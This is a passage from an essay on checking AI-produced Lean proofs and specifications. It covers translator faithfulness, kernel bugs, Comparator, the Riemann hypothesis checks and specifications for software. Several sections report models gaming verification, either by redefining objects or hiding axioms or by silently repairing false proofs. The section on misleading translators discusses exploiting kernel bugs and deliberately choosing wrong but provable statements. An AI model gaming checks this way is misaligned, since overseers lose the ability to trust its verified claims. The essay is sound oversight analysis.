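has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then r doesn't refer to anything. Deciding whether n exists is extremely hard, for the following reasons:

1. For any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. This result comes from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, and nine unknowns are enough.
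2. For the polynomial that belongs to a given program, the smallest n without a solution therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Even a device that solved the halting problem could only test one input at a time. If the program stopped on every input tried so far, it might still run forever on a later one. A proof in computability theory confirms that no cleverer use of the device would help.
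4. More complicated definitions of n, with further layers of "for every" and "there exists", make the question harder still, without limit.

No translator can always either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists, because that would require answering all these questions.

Revising until Lean accepts doesn't get around the problem. Take the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It always has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. This translation compiles anyway:

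```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n}
noncomputable def r₀ : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r₀ + 1) ^ 2 = r₀ ^ 2 + 2 * r₀ + 1 := by ring
```

Here `sInf` gives the smallest element of a set, but Mathlib defines it as 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets `n₀` to 0 and `r₀` to 1, and Lean accepts a statement about a number that the textbook never defined.

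The mathematics is correct, but it limits practice much less than the general claim suggests. A translator can carry the author's assumption that n exists over into Lean without checking it. Mathlib's `Nat.find` also returns the smallest number with a given property, but it requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator can put `sorry` in place of that proof, and the file then shows exactly what the author took for granted. Bastounis and colleagues might not call this a faithful translation when n doesn't exist, but an overseer would find it more useful than a refusal.

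The impossibility proof also assumes that the translator must answer every time, so it doesn't apply to a translator that may abstain. A translator that answered only when it could guarantee a correct answer could be perfectly reliable, and still useful if it didn't abstain too often.

The hardest cases are also an unreliable guide to ordinary ones. No program can decide for every Lean statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems have proved every problem in PutnamBench. Bastounis and colleagues' example is hard because nobody has shown that n exists, whereas mathematicians usually prove that something exists before naming it. Human referees who follow any fixed method face the same limit, and people don't usually see this as a reason to abandon peer review.

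Practical failures are better evidence that translating whole texts is hard. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined Meta's translations of 26 textbooks. For one book, Meta's researchers counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Experts in Meta's study broadly agreed with its LLM judges about one book, so either the quality varied a lot between books or the reviewers applied very different standards.

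### Do translators follow a changed proof?

One can test whether a system translates the argument it receives by changing the argument. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, did this in a study first released in June 2026. They used competition problems from miniF2F and MATH-500 and made 2,637 edits, each to a single place in a statement or proof. There were three kinds:

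- A number edit replaces a number with a similar one. If a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the edited version might have 2x = 16.
- A symbol edit reverses a relation or operation, for instance ≤ to ≥ or + to −.
- A step deletion removes the reason for a step but keeps its result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each Lean output followed the edit or went back to the original. For a deletion, an output counted as following the edit if it left the unsupported claim unproved or assumed it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that followed edits to the miniF2F proofs, excluding cases where Gemini could not find the edited part in the output.

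| System | Number changed | Symbol changed | Reason deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

The first four are theorem provers that the researchers prompted to act as translators, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. When the edited number or symbol could be traced in their output, these five followed the edit only 6.3% of the time on average across both problem sets. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were built to translate proofs, did better but still restored the original more often than not. In one problem, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge's Lean step rewrote it as 2².

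The systems' output reflected edits to the theorem statement more often than edits to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge's output reflected 78.6% of number edits in statements, about twice its rate for proofs. Gemini's reflected only 22.8% even in statements, which suggests that it often recalled or worked out the original problem.

The deletion results are harder to interpret. About two thirds of the smallest Kimina model's outputs that counted as keeping the gap had an empty proof. Without those, its rate of keeping the gap in miniF2F falls from 42.6% to 12.9%. The judge also counted a gap as filled even if Lean could close it with one short tactic, which lowers the rate. Human readers fill small gaps like that all the time, so a low rate here is less worrying than a low rate for false equations.

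The judge seems reliable enough for the number and symbol edits, where it mostly had to find a value in the code. Its verdict matched the value it had copied out in 96.7% of 16,212 cases. The choice of systems is a bigger limitation, because six of the seven use small models and the study includes none of the latest models. Even on the original MATH-500 problems, Gemini's code compiled and matched both the statement and the argument only 26.4% of the time.

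The prompts also asked for code that compiles, which encourages a model to correct a false step. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that instructions to keep errors, or training that rewarded keeping them, might help. A newer model might follow such instructions better, but it would also be better at repairing the proof. The polynomial example shows that GPT-6 Astra can make this kind of repair when the user asks for code that compiles, but one example can't show how often it does.

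### What would a faithful translation of an argument keep?

A translator could have handled the false polynomial proof differently:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h₁ : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ x - 1 := by sorry
  have h₃ : 0 ≤ (x + 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [h₁]
  exact mul_nonneg h₂ h₃
```

This code compiles with warnings. The last two lines show that the conclusion would follow if the three claims were true. A prover can work on each claim separately. It would prove `h₃` and could refute `h₁` and `h₂` by setting x to 0. The theorem is still true, but the file now shows where the argument for it goes wrong.

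The example suggests three requirements. Every substantial claim in the argument needs a formal statement with the same meaning. The formal proof of each claim should use the earlier claims the author relied on, though Lean may fill in routine details. And a false or unsupported step has to stay visible, so the translator must not change the claims once it starts proving them. LeanFlow already freezes theorem statements, and one could also freeze the steps of a proof.

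It's less clear how closely the details must match. Gui and colleagues told their judge to accept two proofs as equivalent if they share a strategy and their main intermediate claims agree, even if Lean proves a step like the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means with a single tactic. By that standard, the Lean proof about the symmetric matrix is probably a different argument. The torus estimate in the Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge, because the strategy is nearly the same but the number of derivatives differs. For a long paper, a list of such differences would be more useful than a single verdict.

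Formal proof also loses much of its appeal when it is used to check an argument, because someone has to compare every important lemma with its formal version, not just read the main statement and its definitions.

### When does an overseer need the argument?

An overseer who only wants to use a theorem doesn't need a faithful translation of its informal proof. The Lean theorem settles whether the flows that OpenAI describes can blow up, even if the paper contains mistakes. The dispute over the external force is about which theorem was worth proving, so checking the paper's argument would not resolve it.

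The informal argument matters more when people want to build on it. A mathematician who applies the paper's torus estimate to a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code, which proves a bound only for functions with m + 5. Methods are also often more useful than the theorems they were invented for. Bastounis and colleagues cite a declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They add that false arguments in the literature could harm later models trained on it.

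Someone who only wants a correct argument that people can read could discard the original and have a model explain the Lean proof in English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check the explanation against both the code and the original argument. The check against the code is necessary, but the check against the original matters only if people still want to know whether the original was right.

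People judging a model do want to know whether its informal argument was sound. Suppose a developer tests a model's reasoning on mathematics before relying on it in a subject where no formal check exists. If another system repairs the model's mistakes while translating its proofs into Lean, a high success rate may mostly reflect the translator's skill. The same problem arises in training. Rewarding a model whenever a translator can turn its written proof into a valid Lean proof does little to teach it to get each step right, because a strong translator will often succeed despite the errors.

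## What must be checked before a Lean-verified claim can be believed?

An overseer who only wants to use a theorem can ignore the written argument, but still has to know that the Lean code proves that theorem. In November 2026, after OpenAI had published hundreds of papers with Lean code, Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide for such readers on Xena. It consists of four questions to ask about a body of Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

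1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet completed all the checks for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Software can do nearly all of the checking, but it can't decide whether the Lean statements match those in the papers.

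### How much is there to read?

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines of Lean. A mathematician who knows the language can read them in under a minute and would notice if they wrongly allowed 0. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes far more code to state. A formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define all the concepts involved.

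The classification of finite simple groups falls in between. The theorem lists all the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof. The file that states the theorem loads over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but only about 5,600 of them contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

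The amount of reading therefore depends on how many concepts the trusted library lacks, and hardly at all on the proof's length. To keep the reading short, Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers is meant for problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra ones.

Liehr and colleagues report that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write it. They trained their research community with a game. A language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle planted error, and the players had to find the error.

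Comparing a Lean file with the claims made about it can reveal problems that no kernel can detect. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on a website written by instances of a language model. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but agents who compared the site's descriptions with the code found 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files prove. They also listed 20 other mismatches. In most of these, the file proves something about its own definition, while the page discusses the real thing that the definition is supposed to represent.

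### Is a proof evidence for the definitions?

Buzzard remarks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof rules out one kind of mistake, because leaving a finite simple group off the statement's list would make the statement false, and no proof of it would compile. For example, if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list.

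A proof of the formalized classification of finite simple groups doesn't rule out mistakes that make the list of groups too long. If the definition of one infinite family were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial. A statement that hasn't been proved yet, such as the Hodge conjecture, has no proof to provide evidence that it was formalized correctly.

Proving further theorems in Lean could replace reading some of the definitions. No sporadic group has the same number of elements as any other finite simple group. A Lean proof that the group called "Monster" in the code is simple and has the right number of elements would therefore show that it is the Monster, however the code defines it. Mathlib already defines "simple" and the number of elements, so a reader could check 26 short statements instead of the definitions of the sporadic groups, but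 would still need to read the definitions of the infinite families.

### Asking the author

A reader also has to know what the original sentence means, and sometimes only its author does. PaperFormalizer, the system that Blanchet describes, therefore involves the author throughout. One agent splits a paper into its definitions and results, and another checks whether each has exactly one sensible reading and whether it is true. If the context settles the meaning, the agent records its reading as an assumption that the author can edit. Otherwise, it stops and asks the author in ordinary mathematical language. The author also decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result. In the finished version, every assumption of a Lean theorem has either a link to the passage it formalizes or a note that the paper never states it.

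The developers tried this on their own paper about how treatments affect outcomes in extreme events. The system recorded 94 readings. Writing the Lean statements raised four more questions that only the authors could answer, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size.

Five of the paper's seven results were false as printed. One was a formula for the effect of a treatment when random noise is extreme. The reviewing agent constructed a case in which half the population is treated at random. The outcomes of the treated half grow in proportion to the noise, while those of the untreated half would level off near 1 even with treatment. The printed formula uses only the treated people and gives an effect of 3/2. The true average effect is 3/4, because the untreated half contributes nothing in the limit. The authors accepted a repair that keeps the formula but adds the missing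 assumptions. The system marks every such change in the paper, so readers can see that the original was wrong.

The conditions were favourable because the authors had built the system and were willing to weaken their theorems. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that doesn't involve the author and has a model compare each formal statement with its source, as LeanFlow does. This is much easier to scale, but the model has to guess the intended meaning wherever the text is ambiguous.

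If a model wrote the paper, it makes more sense for the overseer to choose the reading than to ask the model, because the overseer is the one who will rely on the theorem.

### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Compiling a proof takes little human effort but sometimes requires a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard had also put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious program could delete the user's files.

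The result of checking a proof can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version. Without any change to the code, eight theorems in other files now depended on `Classical.choice`, which their descriptions ruled out. A claim that code compiles should therefore include the Lean version.

Code that compiles might still prove something other than the statement a reader approved, for example by changing the meaning of a term or adding an axiom. For proofs that might be deceptive, the reference manual of Lean recommends a tool called Comparator. The user writes a challenge file that contains only the trusted statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, it can be as short as this:

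```lean
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The untrusted code goes into a separate solution file. Using settings documented in Lean's package index, the user lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit, normally the standard three. Comparator then checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. Jason Rute asked for such a tool in the Lean Zulip chat in May 2025. Rute would tolerate some wrongly rejected proofs but wanted Lean's developers to treat any wrongly accepted proof as seriously as a kernel bug.

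With Comparator, nobody has to read the solution file. But the challenge file must include every definition that the trusted library lacks, so for the classification of finite simple groups, someone would still have to read the 5,600 lines. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, gives seven small demonstrations. Three of them used misleading definitions or types that passed every kernel and that only a reader could catch.

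### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few bugs that mattered. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and several were discovered in July and August.

In the best-known case, Lean accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the official kernel lacked a check. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, because of an unrelated bug. The current version of nanoda had already fixed that bug, and Lean's developers fixed theirs an hour after the report. Kumar believes the timing was a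 coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second kernels. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker found an error that a kernel had missed. Lean has to store complete proofs to make such checks possible, and Paulson compares storing them to driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer.

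Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find further bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a proof offered as genuine, but the result suggests that separately written kernels seldom share a mistake. Copying the design removes much of this benefit. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one in the Collatz case because its developer had copied that part.

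The bugs also showed why Comparator needs a second kernel. Some were harmless as long as the kernel ran separately from the untrusted code. According to Lean's release notes, others could also make Comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda.

A fault outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in Lean's supporting software that made a nonsensical proof appear to have been checked.

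### A kernel with a proof of its own

In October 2026, Lean's developers made thorough checking much easier by adding the command `lake check`, introduced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The command exports a finished proof to a file and checks it again in a sandbox with the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs a hardened version of that kernel and four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

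Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a system of sets in which all the theorems are true. No model can make 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow. Con-leche avoids this extra work and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

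The guarantee has three limits:

- It covers con-leche's algorithm, but a bug in Lean's compiler could still make the running program behave differently. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would have to get past both, which probably requires matching faults in two unrelated compilers.
- Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which is slightly circular. An error there would have to coincide with a kernel bug, though, and other kernels can recheck the proof.
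- It assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.

The assumption about set theory goes slightly beyond ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended ZFC also prove the same theorems of second-order arithmetic, a language that covers whole numbers and sets of them. Most mathematicians would probably be comfortable accepting a Lean proof on that basis.

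Size is a more practical problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and says the current way of running external kernels won't scale that far.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had their biggest test five weeks later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published only a four-page note instead of a paper, because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

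The statement, in contrast, was already in Mathlib under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. In slightly different notation, it is

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 →
  (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number z, and z is not a negative even number, then the real part of z is 1/2. The definition also excludes z = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean requires one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project in which people wrote this definition, before any proof existed. The project also used the theory of zeta and L-functions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which is further evidence that the definitions are right.

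Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of the checks as they came in. The following table shows the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as of late on November 20. The five headline theorems that the code proves are the Riemann Hypothesis and four versions of it for related functions.

| Check | Result | Time or other detail |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | finished the same day |
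| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | identical | 8,322 files |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | only the standard three | |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | accepted | |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | accepted | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Check every file with lean4lean | accepted | five files needed a higher step limit |
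| Compare the five statements with the trusted versions | identical | con-leche's comparison mode |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | unfinished | kernels still running |

Comparing the Mathlib files matters because an altered copy could have changed what `RiemannHypothesis` means. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one type it uses, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

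The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's four questions and declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked this file, although Maier reports that the kernel was still checking it on the morning of November 22. This discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately. Buzzard himself was waiting for Comparator to finish.

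On November 25, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Comparator accepted this proof with all six kernels after five hours.

Mathematicians thus had good reason to believe the theorem within about a day, before anyone could explain the proof. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide to the argument still leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians could believe the theorem this quickly because experts had already examined its statement. Kernels could check a proof of the classification of finite simple groups just as automatically, but someone would first have to read or test the definitions.

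### What if the translator has reason to mislead?

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user. It classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, but training that rewards accepted proofs can lead a model to produce misleading ones even without hostile intent.

AutoformBench and Meta's textbook project showed that models game these checks. The tricks in both, such as redefining a key object or hiding an axiom, all involve the statement, its definitions or the axioms.

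In early December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is one expert's experience, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed. Models have some of the necessary skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find one of the July bugs, according to Lean's release notes. Agents may not have tried because they had easier ways to cheat. If Comparator blocks those, agents will have more reason to exploit kernel bugs.

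If a translator tries to mislead, successful compilation alone is very little evidence for the claim, and compiling the code outside a sandbox is dangerous. Comparing statements and axioms is still reliable if the comparison runs on an exported proof, separately from the untrusted code, and the kernels used are sound. Using several independent kernels makes a hidden exploit much harder. The Collatz case shows that two kernels can wrongly accept the same proof, but a verified kernel such as con-leche has far fewer faults to exploit.

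The match between the formal and informal statements is the weakest point, because the translator may have written thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's argument that a proof supports the definitions is much weaker if the translator misleads on purpose, because it will choose wrong statements that it can prove. Suppose 100 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong and all the correct ones have proofs. If the errors are honest mistakes and 5% of the wrong statements are provable, only 5 of the 905 proved statements are wrong, or about 0.6%. If the errors are deliberate, all 100 wrong statements could have proofs, and a tenth of the proved statements would be wrong.

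It also matters who runs the checks. Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote con-leche, and, as Claude Code, ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. Someone who distrusts Claude can't treat these as separate sources of evidence. Nanoda is a better safeguard, and so is the exported proof, which Sutherland published with instructions so that anyone can repeat the checks on their own machine.

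An overseer can protect the formal statement by settling it before the prover starts, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. New research often needs new concepts, and someone other than the translator then has to write or check the definitions. The overseer can also require proofs of known facts about each new object, with those facts stated entirely in Mathlib's terms.

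## Does the approach work outside mathematics?

Software is the closest case. The informal source is a description of what a program should do, and the formal target is a specification, a precise statement of the program's behaviour that a proof tool can check. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that once proofs become easy to produce, it would be better to have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This would help overseers a great deal, because so much of what AI agents produce is code. But the proof only shows that the code meets the specification, so someone still has to make sure the specification matches what the program should do.

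### What should a sorting function do?

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a translator specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This function meets the specification:

```lean
def badSort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List ℕ) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list, in which no two numbers are in the wrong order. The specification therefore also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. Even this can go wrong. If it means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a function may turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Lean's `Perm` also counts repetitions:

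```lean
def SortSpec (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

For every input, exactly one output meets both conditions. The specification still doesn't limit how long the function may take.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that a unit test checks particular values, such as whether f(3) is 5, while a specification covers all valid inputs. A proof is therefore much stronger than a test if the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, a test may do better, since running `badSort` once on [2, 1, 2] would have exposed its error.

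*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if every correct program meets it, and complete if every program that meets it is correct. For a sorting program, "the output is in ascending order" is sound but incomplete. Such a specification is the software equivalent of a theorem statement that is too weak.

Most specifications have two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition describes what it must do with them. Suppose that P and Q are the intended precondition and postcondition, and that a model writes P′ and Q′ instead. A program that meets the model's version is sure to meet the intended one if

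P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q.

A specification can therefore accept an incorrect program if its precondition is too strong or its postcondition is too weak. For example, if the precondition P′ for a sorting function requires the input list to be in order already, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass.

Programmers can often run a specification, which is rarely possible with a theorem. Xie and colleagues used this to check their benchmark of 1,006 programming problems. They turned most of the postconditions into small programs and tested whether these accepted wrong outputs. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that experts had already reviewed. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in an ordered list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. Its postcondition did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted answers such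 as [−9, −8].

### How often do generated specifications leave something out?

Many benchmarks for verified code give the model a human-written specification. *P³* (2026) compares seven earlier benchmarks, and only two, CLEVER and VERINA, require the model to write the specification as well as the code and proof.

VeriContest also asks for a specification, code and a proof, using Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.4% and a correct specification for 27.2%. GPT-5.5 could prove given code correct 13.8% of the time, and it produced a complete verified program for 6.8% of the problems.

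The proof figures are low partly because the models had to answer in a single reply. When Xie and colleagues let models revise their proofs using Verus's error messages, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a smaller set within ten rounds, while two weaker models proved 4% or less. An agent running a model from late 2026 would probably do much better. It's less clear how much error messages would help with specifications, since Verus can't check whether a specification matches what the user wanted.

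Qian, Dong and colleagues measured this problem directly in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (September 2026). Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 100 problems in each of four programming languages. The model writes a specification, then has to write code that provably meets it. An automatic check compares the specification with a list of human-written requirements hidden from the model, testing for implication in the two directions given above.

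On average, the four models tested produced code that met their own specifications for 71.0% of the problems, but the specification also covered every requirement for only 44.1% of the problems. So nearly four in ten of the verified programs had an incomplete specification. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the automatic check gives no credit for requirements in a form it can't process.

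Qian and colleagues got their best results when the model listed the requirements, checked its specification against the list, and then repaired its code using the verifier's messages. The table below shows Claude Sonnet 5's results with this method.

| Language | Verified (of 100) | Verified, with every requirement covered | Verified when people supplied the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 77 | 31 | 91 |
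| Java | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Rust | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Python | 90 | 85 | 100 |

When people wrote the specification, the model almost always succeeded. C programs are probably the hardest to specify because their specifications must also cover how the program uses memory, including which parts it may change.

Feedback from the verifier mostly helped the models satisfy the specifications they already had. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, feedback raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Lean's error messages had a similar effect on the GPT-5.2 agent that translated textbook theorems. More complete specifications can make proofs harder. When Kimi-K2.7-Code listed the requirements first, its Rust specifications covered an average of 76% of them, up from 70%, but the number of verified programs fell from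 91 to 60.

### 123 libraries and one modest property

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a property that is easy to state for any program. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks. Such proofs have historically taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

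The properties came from fuzz tests, which call a library with huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The libraries already had such tests through OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the exact claim is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries.

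Anthropic, not Claude, chose the general property to prove, and the existing tests determined which parts of each library it applied to. That removes the main opportunity for a model to make its own task easier. A proof also covers far more inputs than testing can, since a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

Claude also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of them and mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When Claude had to fix a bug before completing a proof, the proof covers only the repaired code.

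Never crashing is a modest property, however. `badSort` has it, and so would a decompression program that returned the wrong file. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with no dynamically loaded libraries, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faults in real hardware. Most computers use other processors, such as x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers an entire Linux program on x86.

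Two smaller parts of Anthropic's project dealt with more than crashes. The first proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's official standard, RFC 1950. The standard is written in English, so it had to be translated into formal language, and a mistake in the translation could have let faulty code pass. The second produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test whether the new interpreter behaves like Python, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both it and the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the remaining differences were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the formal description is faithful, but the test was possible only because a working Python interpreter already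 existed.

New software usually has nothing comparable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but don't think it shows that the code is correct, because Claude also wrote the formal description and the properties. They think the hard part of verification is now choosing the specification and the model of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal methods but gains little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for very different claims.

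### Checking a chatbot's answer against a policy

Companies also write rules in ordinary language, and a chatbot answering customers' questions can get them wrong. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates such rules into logic and compares a language model's answers with them. AWS previewed the service in December 2024 and released it in August 2025.

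AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a process that starts with a customer's document, such as a staff handbook. The service extracts variables and rules from the text and translates the rules into logic. The customer can then review and edit the result, which AWS calls a policy. When the chatbot produces an answer, the service checks it against the policy and explains any conflict.

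In an example from AWS, an airline's document says that corrections to the spelling of a name on a ticket must be submitted by email within 24 hours of purchase. In simplified form, the rule could be

accepted → (by_email ∧ hours ≤ 24).

Suppose a customer who bought a ticket three days ago asks about a misspelled name, and the chatbot answers, "Email us and we'll correct it." The answer implies that `accepted` and `by_email` are true while `hours` is 72. This contradicts the rule, so the service can flag the answer.

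Now suppose that the translator had reversed the arrow:

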